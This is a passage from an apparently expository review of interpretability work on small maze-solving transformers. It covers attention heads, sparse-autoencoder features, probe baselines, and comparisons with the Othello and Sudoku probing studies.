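to the semicolon's residual stream, where **t** is a cell's embedding and the superscript is the number of the head. If the list had the cells the other way round, the two heads would swap positions but write the same sum, apart from anything they copied from Stan's position vectors. Each connection would get nearly the same vector regardless of how the library happened to write it.

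Terry's heads seemed to specialise in even or odd cells within particular regions of the maze, a pattern the researchers describe as much less striking than Stan's.

The attention patterns also revealed an oddity that would have been easy to miss with probes. In the 6×6 maze that the researchers plotted, Stan's heads switched after position 100 to attending five and seven positions back. Those positions hold the cells of the previous connection, so each semicolon after that point would collect the wrong pair. The connection list of a full 5×5 maze ends at position 96, and longer lists were probably much rarer in Stan's training. A probe that failed on these late entries would not have shown why.

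### How a sparse autoencoder works

Spies and colleagues used what they had learned about the heads to decide where to look, which was at the semicolons just after the first layer. To find out which directions the network used there, they trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

The motivation for SAEs is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) describes this as a network representing more features than it has neurons by giving each one its own direction in activation space. With more directions than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so they overlap. This works reasonably well if only a few features are present at once, but it makes a single neuron respond to many unrelated things, so examining neurons one by one won't reveal the features.

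An SAE tries to undo this. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector **x** into a longer list of numbers **z**, and the decoder uses **z** to rebuild the original vector. In a common version,

**z** = ReLU(W_enc(**x** − **b**_pre) + **b**_enc)

**x̂** = W_dec **z** + **b**_dec,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the matrices W and vectors **b** are learned. Each entry of **z** is the activation of one SAE feature. Each column of W_dec is that feature's direction, so the reconstruction **x̂** is a weighted sum of feature directions plus a constant vector.

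Training minimises the loss

‖**x̂** − **x**‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises activity in **z**, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the second term, an SAE with more features than dimensions could reconstruct every vector perfectly, and we would learn nothing from it. The penalty on activity favours a set of directions of which only a few are needed to reconstruct each vector.

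In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method to extract interpretable features from a one-layer language model. According to Anthropic, they split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Spies and colleagues used smaller SAEs with 2,048 features, four times the residual stream's 512 dimensions. On average, about 21 features were active at a time for Terry and 28 for Stan, or about 1% and 1.4% of the total.

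Mazes fit the sparsity assumption well in one respect. The 7×7 grid has 84 possible connections, but each semicolon follows the listing of a single connection. If the network uses a separate direction for each connection, only one of the 84 needs to be active at a semicolon.

An SAE is useful for studying a network only if its reconstruction keeps the information the network uses. To check this, the researchers replaced the residual stream after the first layer with the SAE's reconstruction and let the rest of the network run as usual. For comparison, they also replaced the stream with zeros.

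| Network | Active features, on average | Error, original activations | Error, SAE reconstruction | Error, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stan | 28.4 | 6.35 | 6.35 | 8.61 |
| Terry | 20.9 | 8.18 | 8.18 | 8.52 |

Spies and colleagues conclude that the SAEs capture all the relevant information. The evidence is fairly convincing for Stan, where feeding zeros to the later layers raised the average error per token by 36% and using the SAE didn't raise it at all. For Terry, the zeros raised the error by only 4%. Later layers that receive only zeros have no information about the maze, so a measure that barely changes when that information is removed isn't a good test of whether the SAE preserved it.

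The errors are strangely high. If they are the usual cross-entropy, guessing uniformly among the 49 cells and a dozen or so other symbols would score about 4.1, and both networks do worse. This may be because the average includes tokens that the networks never had to learn to predict, such as the shuffled connection list. The path would then make up a small part of the score, and the SAE could lose information that mattered for the path with little effect on the total.

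Other evidence for Terry's SAE is somewhat better. The SAE reproduced the activation vectors with a very small error, and in the one example shown, Terry produced the same path with the reconstruction as without it. The most direct check would be to measure the share of mazes that each network still solves when it runs on the reconstruction.

### One feature per connection, or two

An SAE produces 2,048 unlabeled features. Spies and colleagues first tried to find the ones that represented a given connection by comparing the features active in mazes with and without it. This worked for only some connections. The relevant features didn't all change by the same amount, and opening a connection could also change the correct path and, with it, the features related to the path.

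They instead used decision trees, which classify examples through a series of threshold tests, such as whether feature 250 is above a certain value. For each connection, the researchers took 10,000 SAE feature vectors from semicolons, half with the connection present and half without, and trained a tree to tell the two groups apart. The features a tree used in its tests were the ones that carried the connection.

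In Terry, a single SAE feature was almost always enough to represent a connection. For example, the feature for the connection between (4,4) and (4,5) was most active at the semicolon immediately after that connection. The SAE results suggest that Terry represents each connection with its own direction, much as the linear probing studies had assumed.

Stan's trees instead used two features for each connection. One was specific to that connection, like Terry's, and was active whichever of the two cells came first. The other, feature 1422, appeared in the trees for every connection. The researchers describe it as a generic semicolon feature and call the arrangement a compositional code, because two features together represent each connection. A second SAE trained on Stan gave the same result, so the code wasn't an accident of one SAE training run.

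They suspect the cause is Stan's position vectors, which Terry lacks, because Stan may not fully separate them from its representation of the maze. This is a plausible guess, but the networks also differ in their number of heads, and comparing one network of each kind can't settle the question.

The role of feature 1422 isn't entirely clear either. If it were equally active at every semicolon, it wouldn't help distinguish one semicolon from another, and including it in the trees would serve no purpose. Its activation presumably varies with the connection that has just appeared, or with whether the semicolon belongs to one of the late entries where Stan's attention shifts.

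Still, nobody had predicted Stan's code, and it's the best example in the maze work of what exploration can offer. A linear probe returns one direction per connection, so it might have classified Stan's connections well, but it would have blended the two features with no sign that there were two. This matters for anyone who wants to edit the map, as Spies and colleagues later did.

The method was only partly unsupervised, though, because the decision trees needed labels. To train them, the researchers had to assume that connections were the right facts to look for and that the semicolon after each one was the right place to look. In Peng and colleagues' terms, the connections were inputs and the way each network encodes them was the output.

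The labels were less necessary for Terry than for Stan. If a feature is active only after one particular connection, a person could identify it by reading the entries where it is most active. Peng and colleagues describe a way to automate this for text, in which a language model reads strongly and weakly activating examples and proposes what the strong ones have in common. The same approach might have identified Terry's features without a list of connections. Stan's generic feature would have been harder to identify because its strongest activations follow no obvious trend.

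Selecting features with labels also leaves most of the SAE unexplained. If Terry has one feature for each of 84 possible connections, these would make up about 4% of the total. Spies and colleagues report that the predominant features in both networks were more distributed and harder to interpret, and they suggest that a stronger sparsity penalty might suppress them. These features could be a by-product of training or represent something about the maze that no one has thought to label. A decision tree trained to find connections can't distinguish between these possibilities, and the second is the kind of discovery that is supposed to justify the unsupervised approach.

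### Whether the heads and the features agree

By this point, Spies and colleagues had two accounts of how the networks represent connections, one from the attention heads and one from the SAEs. If both were right, the vectors that the heads write at a semicolon should match the directions of the SAE features found there.

For Stan, they calculated what heads 3, 5 and 7 write for each connection:

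Σₕ Σ꜀ a꜀ʰ W_OVʰ **t**꜀,

where *h* runs over the three heads, *c* runs over the two cells of the connection, **t**꜀ is the embedding of cell *c*, and a꜀ʰ is the attention that head *h* gives it, averaged over 100 examples. They compared this vector with the SAE's direction for the same connection by taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The match was excellent, but only after they had combined each specific feature with the generic one. They used

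(specific direction) − 0.6 × (generic direction),

and chose the coefficient −0.6 because it gave the highest similarity.

Fitting a number to maximise agreement and then reporting that agreement makes the result look somewhat better than it is. But all the connections shared the same number, so although fitting it could raise the general level of similarity, it couldn't by itself make each connection's vector line up with the right pair of cells.

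The minus sign needs explaining because SAE feature activations can't be negative, so a reconstruction can add the generic direction but never subtract it. Perhaps each specific direction includes some of what all semicolons have in common, such as the semicolon's own embedding. The heads don't write that part, so subtracting it would bring the two vectors closer together. If so, the coefficient corrects for how the SAE divided information among its features, and is weak evidence of how Stan combines them.

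The researchers saw two other reasons not to rely on cosine similarity alone. A head and a feature might serve the same purpose even if they point in slightly different directions. The SAE also reads the residual stream after the first layer's feed-forward network, which could have altered the heads' output. So the researchers also tested how changing a head affected the features. In 500 examples, they replaced one head's output at the semicolon after a given connection with that head's average output in mazes without the connection. They then measured how much the connection's SAE feature changed.

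In Stan, the features responded to the heads identified in the attention analysis, and the maze was divided among those heads in the same way as before. Some response was inevitable because, in the first layer, information about a cell can reach the semicolon only through attention. Any feature that identifies a connection therefore has to depend on some of the heads, so the evidence is in which heads affected which features. The researchers scaled the results so that the largest effect for each head counted as 100%. This shows which features a head affects most, but not whether one head has a much larger effect than another.

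Replacing the heads' outputs in Terry also noticeably changed the features, but Spies and colleagues found no clear pattern in the changes. Terry therefore has the simpler features of the two networks but the heads that are harder to understand. Its feed-forward network might explain this, if it converts a mixture of the four heads' outputs into one direction per connection. A researcher could test this by training another SAE on Terry's residual stream between the attention heads and the feed-forward network, to see whether the single features are already there.

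## Do the researcher's categories match the network's?

Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained their probes to detect walls, so the scores measure only how well the probes can predict walls from jirpy's activations. If the network divides up a maze differently, the probes won't reveal it. Spies and colleagues raise this as a general objection to linear probes, which they say find features "defined in an imposed ontology", meaning a list of facts the researcher drew up beforehand. The choice of list mattered in studies of Othello and Sudoku, where researchers started with the wrong one.

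### Black and white, or mine and yours

Linear probes failed to classify Othello squares as empty, black or white, but succeeded once Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs as "mine", for the player about to move, and "yours". With the original labels, the probes scored at most 75.0% at any layer, compared with 61.8% for always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game.

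The new labels helped because the player to move changes every turn. Suppose that for some square the network stores a value *m*, which is +1 if the disc there belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Suppose it also stores a value *t*, which is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. There are four cases:

| Player to move | Disc on the square | *t* | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
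| Black | black | +1 | +1 |
| White | black | −1 | −1 |
| Black | white | +1 | −1 |
| White | white | −1 | +1 |

A linear probe can identify "mine" from *m* alone, but it can't identify black discs. Its score has the form *am* + *bt* + *k*. The two cases with a black disc score *k* + (*a* + *b*) and *k* − (*a* + *b*), and the two with a white disc score *k* − (*a* − *b*) and *k* + (*a* − *b*). Both pairs average *k*, so no threshold can put both black cases on one side and both white cases on the other.

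A probe with a hidden layer doesn't have this problem. Two hidden units are enough, since

ReLU(*m* + *t* − 1) + ReLU(−*m* − *t* − 1)

equals 1 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. The non-linear probes in the first Othello study probably did something similar, combining two simple facts from the network into a third that the network didn't store in that form.

The linear probes' score of 75% fits this explanation well. Averaged over a game, about 34 of the 64 squares are filled. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score about 73%.

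Storing ownership also makes sense because the rules are the same for both players. If the network stored colours, it would need separate calculations for Black's and White's legal moves. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues found some attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. Each of these heads therefore switches between odd and even positions from one turn to the next.

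*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes from this episode the lesson that a network's variables "need not be the ones we expect".

### Rows, columns and boxes

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) made a similar correction with Sudoku in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*. A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, and each digit from 1 to 9 must appear exactly once in every row, column and 3×3 box. That makes 27 groups of nine cells, and each cell belongs to three of them.

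The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million puzzles written as text. Each token places one digit in one cell. Each sequence lists the clues, a marker that ends them, and the steps of a solver that fills in forced digits and otherwise guesses, backtracking when a guess fails. The trained network solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles. The researchers then trained linear probes on its activations at the marker, using 5,120 puzzles, and tested the probes on another 1,280.

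The researchers first assumed that the network stored the grid cell by cell, and trained 81 probes to predict the digit in each cell. Accuracy rose to 80% after layer 4 and stayed there. This is far better than chance but surprisingly low, given that these digits appear directly in the clues.

With the Othello relabelling in mind, they next tested for candidates, the digits that the rules still allow in a cell. They used 729 probes, one for each combination of cell and digit. In layers 4 to 6, the probes got all nine answers right for every cell. This result could suggest that the network keeps a list of candidates for each cell, but they investigated further.

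The researchers also compared the directions of the probes. For a given digit, probes for two cells with no group in common were nearly at right angles. The cosine between two probes was about 0.33 if their cells shared one group and about 0.65 if they shared two, such as a row and a box.

Simple geometry explains these numbers. A digit is a candidate in an empty cell if it is absent from the cell's row, column and box. If *p* is 1 when the digit is present in a group and 0 when it is absent, the condition is

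*p*(row) + *p*(column) + *p*(box) < ½,

which is just a weighted sum and a threshold. Suppose the network stores each *p* along its own direction, and that these directions are at right angles and of equal length. The best direction for reading a candidate is then

−(**u**(row) + **u**(column) + **u**(box)).

Two such sums that have *k* terms in common have a cosine of *k*/3:

| Groups that two cells share | Cosine if the network stores groups | Cosine measured at layer 6 |
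|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.02 to 0.06 |
| One | 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.34 |
| Two | 0.67 | 0.65 to 0.66 |

Kniazev and Fijalkow then tested for the groups directly, using 243 probes for whether a given digit is present in a given row, column or box. These probes also scored 100% in the middle layers and, unlike the candidate probes, still scored 100% in the last layer.

Storing groups also explains why the first probes levelled off at 80%. Suppose there is a 5 in row 1, column 7, another in row 7, column 1, and a third in row 2, column 2. The top left cell's row, column and box all contain a 5, yet the cell itself holds some other digit. Facts about groups are enough to work out the candidates but not always the contents. (The paper gives the rule for candidates backwards at one point, but its formal definition is correct.)

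To check that the network uses these directions, the researchers took 300 grids where it was about to put a digit *d* in a certain cell. They edited its activations to indicate that *d* was already present in that cell's row, column and box. If **x**₁ is the activation vector before the placement, **x**₂ is the vector after it, and **w** is a probe direction of length 1, the edited vector is

**x**₁ + Σ (**w** · **x**₂ − **w** · **x**₁) **w**, summed over the three groups.

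At layer 4, the edit cut the score for the placement from about 17 to about −8 and changed the network's top prediction in more than 99% of cases. The new top prediction was legal on the original grid in 73% of cases, so the edit usually didn't just produce nonsense.

This is good evidence that the network uses the directions, but weaker evidence that it represents information in groups. The three directions together point almost exactly opposite to the candidate direction for that cell, so an edit to a cell-by-cell list of candidates would have looked much the same. The 99% figure also isn't limited to the layers where the code is clear. Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the code emerges at layer 4, but editing the earliest layer they tried still changed the top prediction in 98.7% of cases, although it lowered the score by less.

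The researchers' experiments on attention heads distinguish the two forms better. One head attends mostly to columns 4 to 6, another to rows 7 to 9, and a third to the central box. When they replaced a head's output with its average, the scores of illegal placements rose by 0.94 to 1.69 in that head's region and fell slightly in a comparison region. A network that kept 81 separate lists would have no obvious reason to divide the work this way.

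The assumption that the network works with cells was wrong for the middle layers, but it holds in the last layer. There, the researchers found 91 neurons, covering all 81 cells, that each respond when a particular cell has only one candidate left. Disabling a cell's neurons cut the probability of the correct placement there by 0.59 on average, without suppressing a forced placement elsewhere on the same grid.

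### How far revising the hypothesis can go

Supporters of probes can fairly answer the objection about imposed categories by pointing out that supervised linear probes provided the evidence for the better categories in both games. Trying a new hypothesis also takes little work, since the researcher can reuse the recorded activations and change only the labels. In Sudoku, the decisive clue was in the weights of probes the researchers had already trained.

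Partial scores can prompt this kind of revision. The 75% in Othello and the 80% in Sudoku were well above chance and nearly constant over several layers, as we'd expect if the labels only partly matched something the network stored. Jirpy's wall probes, at a little over 90%, may be a similar case. On 6×6 mazes, 90% overall would mean about 88% on the interior sides, the only ones that vary. If every cell is reachable and there are no loops, always predicting an opening would score 58% on those sides.

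Still, a partial score may have other causes. Jirpy makes mistakes on nearly a fifth of mazes, so it might store walls but get some wrong. The threshold may also be off. Kniazev and Fijalkow set the thresholds for their 243 probes on grids with few digits. Those thresholds didn't suit the fuller grids at later steps of the solution, and accuracy fell towards zero, although in the middle layers the probes still ranked present digits above absent ones almost perfectly.

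The reply is weaker on where new hypotheses come from. Nanda got the idea for "mine" and "yours" from examining individual neurons, not from the failed probes. He found a neuron that responded to white on D1 and black on E2 on one player's turns, and to the opposite colours on the other's. In terms of ownership, it responded to the same pattern on every turn. Probes for "mine" and "yours" then confirmed the hypothesis.

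A perfect score is a bigger problem than a partial one because it gives researchers no reason to keep looking. Kniazev and Fijalkow had 100% accuracy with candidates and kept investigating only because they checked the angles.

Even the corrected Othello probes may not be the last word. A full set has 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tried a probe that treats squares and states as separate ingredients. It learns a vector **r** for each square and a vector **f** for each state, and turns the network's activations into a matrix **B** that records which state goes with which square. The score for a given combination is

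**r**ᵀ **B** **f**.

This probe used 52 numbers per square and two per state, and was 99% accurate with about 58% as many parameters as the linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to the same size by a standard method cut their accuracy to 85%. The learned vectors also reflected the layout of the board, since about 60% of the squares whose vectors were closest to a given square's vector were its neighbours on the board.

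Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself stores the board this way. They also concede that a researcher needs to know in advance what structure to look for. Someone who didn't know Othello wouldn't think to split the board into squares and states.

One of their controls would be useful for Sudoku too. They trained the same probe on artificial activations, made by adding up a random vector for each square and state, and some of the board's layout still appeared. Row and column distances explained 24% of the variation in similarity between square vectors for the artificial activations and 54% for the real network. In Sudoku, cells that share a row tend to have similar candidates, so the angles between probes might also partly reflect the puzzles themselves. The close match with *k*/3 makes it unlikely that the puzzles fully explain the angles, but the control would show how much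 they contribute.

The hardest case for the reply is a form that a researcher wouldn't think to try. The small path-finding transformers of Cohen and colleagues are the best example because their input closely resembles a maze prompt. It lists a graph's edges in random order, with a marker after each one. The researchers noticed that second-layer heads attended to the markers of edges touching the current node or the target, so they examined what those markers contained. After averaging over many shuffled versions of each graph, they found that distances between the markers' vectors had a correlation of 0.92 with distances in the spectral decomposition of the line graph.

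A researcher who used only connection probes on this network would probably have been satisfied with the results, but would have missed the coordinates that seem to guide the choice of route. The second-layer heads have to pick out edges that touch a given node, so each marker must carry some information about its two endpoints, which a probe could probably read. The coordinates, however, describe an edge's place in the whole graph. The path-finding algorithm that Cohen and colleagues based on them solved 99.32% of test cases, compared with 99.42% for the network.

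Exploration still required a hypothesis. Attention maps showed the researchers where to look, but the researchers recognised the coordinates only because they knew some graph theory and guessed which decomposition to compare them with. That guess could have failed, as a probe can.

### Rival forms for the 3×3 maze

Walls are only one way to describe the maze from the first section. Its origin is (1,0), on the left of the middle row, and its target is (2,0), directly below. A network could also store how far each cell is from the target, or which way to go from each cell:

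```
steps to the target        next step towards the target

    6   5   4                  →   ↓   ↓
    7   4   3                  ↑   →   ↓
    0   1   2                  ●   ←   ←
```

Researchers have found evidence for forms like these in other networks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used linear probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, to read the direction from which it plans to step onto each square. Arghal and colleagues tested for distance because they thought a goal-directed agent was likely to track it. The only distance they found was a rough estimate of how far the agent was from the goal.

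A third alternative is regions. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) proposes that path-finding transformers store, at each node, the set of nodes reachable from it within a certain number of steps. Each layer copies the set stored at a node on the edge of this set and merges the two, so the set can double in size.

Each form makes different predictions about what linear probes should find:

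| Assumed form | Linear wall probes | What would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Walls | Perfect | Unreadable until the connection list ends |
| Connections | Perfect | Each one readable at its own semicolon |
| Regions | Good in early layers, then worse | Cells further apart become linked in later layers |
| Distance to the target | Partial | Values change when the target moves |
| Next step from each cell | Perfect if there are no loops | Some arrows reverse when the target moves |

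Walls and connections are the hardest to tell apart. Once the list is complete, a wall is a missing connection, so a probe for one is a probe for the other with the sign reversed. They differ while the network is still processing the list. At position 20, only five of the eight connections have appeared, so the input doesn't yet determine whether any given remaining pair is a wall.

The order of the prompt also rules out some forms at the semicolons, because the target comes after the connection list and a transformer of this kind can't look ahead. So the features that Spies and colleagues found at the semicolons in Stan and Terry can't represent distances or next steps to the target. Jirpy's probes read the marker that opens the path, where every form in the table is possible.

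If jirpy stored next steps, its wall probes could still score perfectly. In a loop-free maze that reaches every cell, each cell except the target has one arrow, and together the arrows use every connection exactly once. The 3×3 maze has eight arrows and eight connections. A connection between cells *a* and *b* is open if *a* points to *b* or *b* points to *a*, so a probe only has to add two values:

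open(*a*, *b*) = next(*a* → *b*) + next(*b* → *a*).

This is similar to the Sudoku candidates, where the score was perfect even though the network used a different form. The angles could again reveal the difference, because each connection's direction would be the sum of the directions for two opposite arrows.

If the network stored only connections, however, a linear probe generally couldn't recover the arrows, because the right way out of (1,2) depends on what lies beyond each of its three openings. The probe would still get some arrows right, because a dead end such as (0,2) has only one exit. A fair test would therefore need a baseline probe that receives the true connections and the target. The Sokoban study included a similar baseline, which received the raw observation of the puzzle.

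Mazes with loops would provide another test. If we open the wall between (1,0) and (2,0), the maze has nine connections but still only eight arrows. If the network stored only next steps, wall probes should then miss at least one opening. Ivanitskiy and colleagues ran jirpy on mazes with extra passages, where it matched the shortest path 70.7% of the time, so they could probe its activations on the same mazes.

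Distances contain less information than arrows. The distances of joined cells always differ by one, but so do those of (0,1) and (0,2), which have a wall between them. The distances in the diagram fit two mazes, one in which (0,1) opens onto (1,1) and one in which it opens onto (0,2). Even a non-linear probe couldn't use the distances to determine which maze was correct. A linear probe would do worse, because the difference between joined cells can be +1 or −1, and a single threshold can't pick out both.

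If the network represented regions, the probe results would change with depth. While each set includes only cells one step away, being in a cell's set means being directly connected to it. After several merges, (1,0) and (2,0) would be in each other's sets despite the wall between them, and information about individual walls might fade. Jirpy's wall probes did peak at layer 2 and then decline, but this could equally mean that the network had switched from representing the walls to representing the path. Also, the search study places the sets at each node's own tokens, whereas the wall probes read only one marker.

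A network may also use several forms at once. Nanda and colleagues could read from the Othello network both who owns each disc and which discs the latest move had flipped, though they hadn't expected it to encode the flips. Jirpy might similarly represent connections in its second layer and next steps in its sixth.

These five forms are not the only possibilities. In the Manhattan network, Beckmann and colleagues sorted intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves, and 91% of the intersections had a direction closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. They also found what they call a goal compass, a circular arrangement of directions that indicates the destination's bearing. When they disabled it, the network still made legal moves but became much worse at reaching distant destinations.

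A compass that points towards the goal works well on a street grid, where heading that way usually gets you closer. In the 3×3 maze, it would point straight down from the origin, into a wall. A maze network could still have such a compass, but probes for walls would not detect it.

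## Is a decoded maze more than the prompt restated?

Even if a researcher has picked the right categories and the probes score well, a probe that recovers a maze's connections may only show that the network has retained its input, because the prompt lists every connection. This second objection is more serious for mazes than for Othello, where the transcript never states the colour of a disc and the network has to infer it.

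The objection is correct that a decoded maze adds no information, because the prompt already determines every wall. At most, a probe can show that the network has moved the information or changed its form. A probe's score is evidence of this only to the extent that it exceeds what the probe could have scored without the network.

### What guessing scores

In a fully connected, loop-free 6×6 maze, 24 of the 144 combinations of cell and direction are outer walls. Of the other 120, 70 are open, because each of the 35 connections is counted from both sides. Someone who had never seen the maze could get 94 of the 144 right, or 65%, by guessing "wall" around the edge and "open" everywhere else.

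Jirpy's probes averaged a little over 90% at their best layer, and the probes for weak networks never exceeded 80%. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests reading every probe score against a floor, which is what some simple part of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict. The measure is

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling for a maze is 100% because the prompt determines every wall. A score of 90% is 71% of the way from the guessing floor to the ceiling, and a score of 80% is 42% of the way. These figures stay the same if we leave the outer walls out of both the score and the floor.

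But the floor depends on the mazes. Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained jirpy on sparser mazes of varying size, and in a sparse maze it pays to guess "wall" everywhere:

| Connections in a 6×6 maze | Best guess for interior sides | Correct out of 144 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 (fully connected) | open | 94 | 65% |
| 20 | wall | 104 | 72% |
| 15 | wall | 114 | 79% |

If the mazes behind the probe scores had only about 15 connections each, the probes on the weak networks might have done little better than guessing. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that the outer walls inflate accuracy at the edges, but they don't report a baseline for the whole maze. Spies and colleagues avoided the problem by training their decision trees on equal numbers of examples with and without each connection, so guessing would score 50% for any maze.

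### Control tasks

A high score can also come from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and probes that gave each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For comparison, they built a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They call the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones its selectivity.

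| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned the random tags nearly as well as the real ones, so its score is weak evidence about ELMo. The untrained network kept ELMo's word vectors but had random weights in the layers that combine words. Probes on it were almost as accurate as probes on the trained second layer, and only their selectivity clearly differed. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

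Selectivity also changes the ranking of ELMo's two layers. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate but less selective, perhaps because each word's identity was easier to read there. Jirpy's probes peaked at layer 2 and then declined. Part of that pattern could similarly reflect how easily the prompt can be read from each layer.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them. Mazes illustrate the difficulty. The closest copy of the original control task would colour each possible connection red or blue at random, then train a probe to predict the colour at the semicolon after the connection. If the network has a separate direction for each of the 84 connections, a linear probe could memorise all the colours, and selectivity would be low. But the maze researchers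 wanted to show that the network recognises the connection, whereas recognising the word was the uninteresting explanation for ELMo.

A more suitable control comes from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

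For jirpy, a researcher could shuffle the wall labels between mazes, separately for each cell and direction. Every side would keep its usual share of walls, but the labels would no longer match the maze. Each probe has only 256 weights, far too few to memorise thousands of shuffled labels, so on new mazes the probes should do no better than guessing. Selectivity would then be about 25 points for fully connected mazes.

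This would rule out memorisation but wouldn't answer the objection about the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That may be so, but it doesn't show how much of the encoding the network computed and how much was already in the prompt. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a different criticism of control tasks. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best model for the control task only memorises each word's tag.

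A fairer control for mazes might use facts that are in the prompt but don't affect the path. For example, the library randomly chooses which cell of each connection to write first. If probes could read this order as easily as the connection itself, the network would seem to be storing the text of the prompt. If they could read only the connection, the network would have kept the maze's layout without the order in which the cells were written.

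The evidence on this is limited. Stan's connection features respond to the two cells in either order. But the five strongest examples that Spies and colleagues show for one of Terry's features all have the cells in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 16.

Belinkov also lists limits that no control task removes. A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the property, the result may depend on the dataset, and the researcher has to choose the property in advance. In one experiment he reviews, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found that probes could learn a property even when it was useless for the network's own task. A maze network might likewise retain the connection list because nothing in training made the network discard it. Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about a representation are hard to justify, but relative claims, such as which layer makes a property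 easier to extract, are more defensible.

### What the network must add

Li and colleagues designed their 2025 definition of a world model partly to exclude trivial cases of this kind. It links the world, the input, the network's activations and the model:

```
 prompt X ---- f₁ ----> activations Z ---- f₂ ----> output Y
    ^                        |
    α                        g
    |                        v
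 maze W ------ φ -----> list of walls M
```

The symbols are the same as before, with f₂ added for the part of the network after the layer under study. The basic requirement is still that both routes from W to M give the same list. Li and colleagues then define three further conditions:

| Condition | Formal version | For a maze |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No simple h satisfies h(x) = g(f₁(x)) | No simple function of the prompt gives the same walls |
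| Emergent | No simple h satisfies h(f₂(z)) = g(z) | No simple function of the output gives the same walls |
| Causal | Some q and φ₂ satisfy q(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)) | The walls predict an aspect of the output, q, that varies between mazes |

"Simple" should mean about the same thing for h as for the probe, so if the probe is linear, h should be linear too.

The "learned" condition is easy to overlook. Li and colleagues point out that statistics on which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography, so finding one inside a language model doesn't prove that the network built it. Garg re-examined four well-known probing studies (on geography, Othello boards, truth and user demographics) by comparing their results with baselines computed from the input text alone. Some of the claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

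### Pairing the cells

To apply this condition to mazes, consider a 2×2 grid with cells A, B, C and D, and two mazes with two connections each:

```
 A---B        A   B
              |   |
 C---D        C   D
```

The first maze is {AB, CD} and the second is {AC, BD}. Both use the same tokens. Each can be written in eight ways, because the two connections can go in either order, and so can the two cells in each connection.

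A linear function of the input gives each token a weight that may depend on its position, then adds the weights to get a score. Across the eight versions of either maze, each cell appears exactly twice in each of the four positions a cell can occupy. Both mazes therefore have the same average score whatever the weights, so no threshold can separate every version of one maze from every version of the other.

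A linear rule can classify at most 12 of the 16 strings correctly, or 75%. The first maze's strings include "AB, CD" and "DC, BA", and the second's include "AC, BD" and "DB, CA". At each position, the first pair contains the same two cells as the second pair, so the rule gives the two pairs equal total scores. It can therefore classify at most three of these four strings correctly, and the 16 strings divide into four such groups.

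To do better, the network has to combine the two cells within each entry, so pairing cells takes real computation. Fully connected mazes don't remove this requirement, although in a connected 2×2 maze it disappears, because the two cells beside the only wall appear once each and the others twice. It returns at 3×3:

```
(0,0)---(0,1)---(0,2)        (0,0)   (0,1)---(0,2)
                  |            |       |       |
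(1,0)---(1,1)   (1,2)        (1,0)   (1,1)   (1,2)
  |               |            |               |
(2,0)---(2,1)---(2,2)        (2,0)---(2,1)---(2,2)
```

In both of these mazes, (0,0) and (1,1) appear once in the connection list and the other seven cells twice.

Counts can still determine some mazes completely, including the 3×3 maze from the first section. Its top-left corner appears twice and has only two possible ways out, so both are open. The cell below appears once, for its connection to the corner, so its other two possible ways out are walls. The rest follows by similar steps. A linear probe can't carry out all of this reasoning, but it can use the counts to improve on a fixed guess. The counts would be especially useful in jirpy's sparser mazes, where a cell that never appears must have walls on all four sides.

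A good baseline for jirpy's probes would therefore be the score of a linear probe that receives only the number of times each cell appears. Neither maze study reports this baseline.

### The missing untrained network

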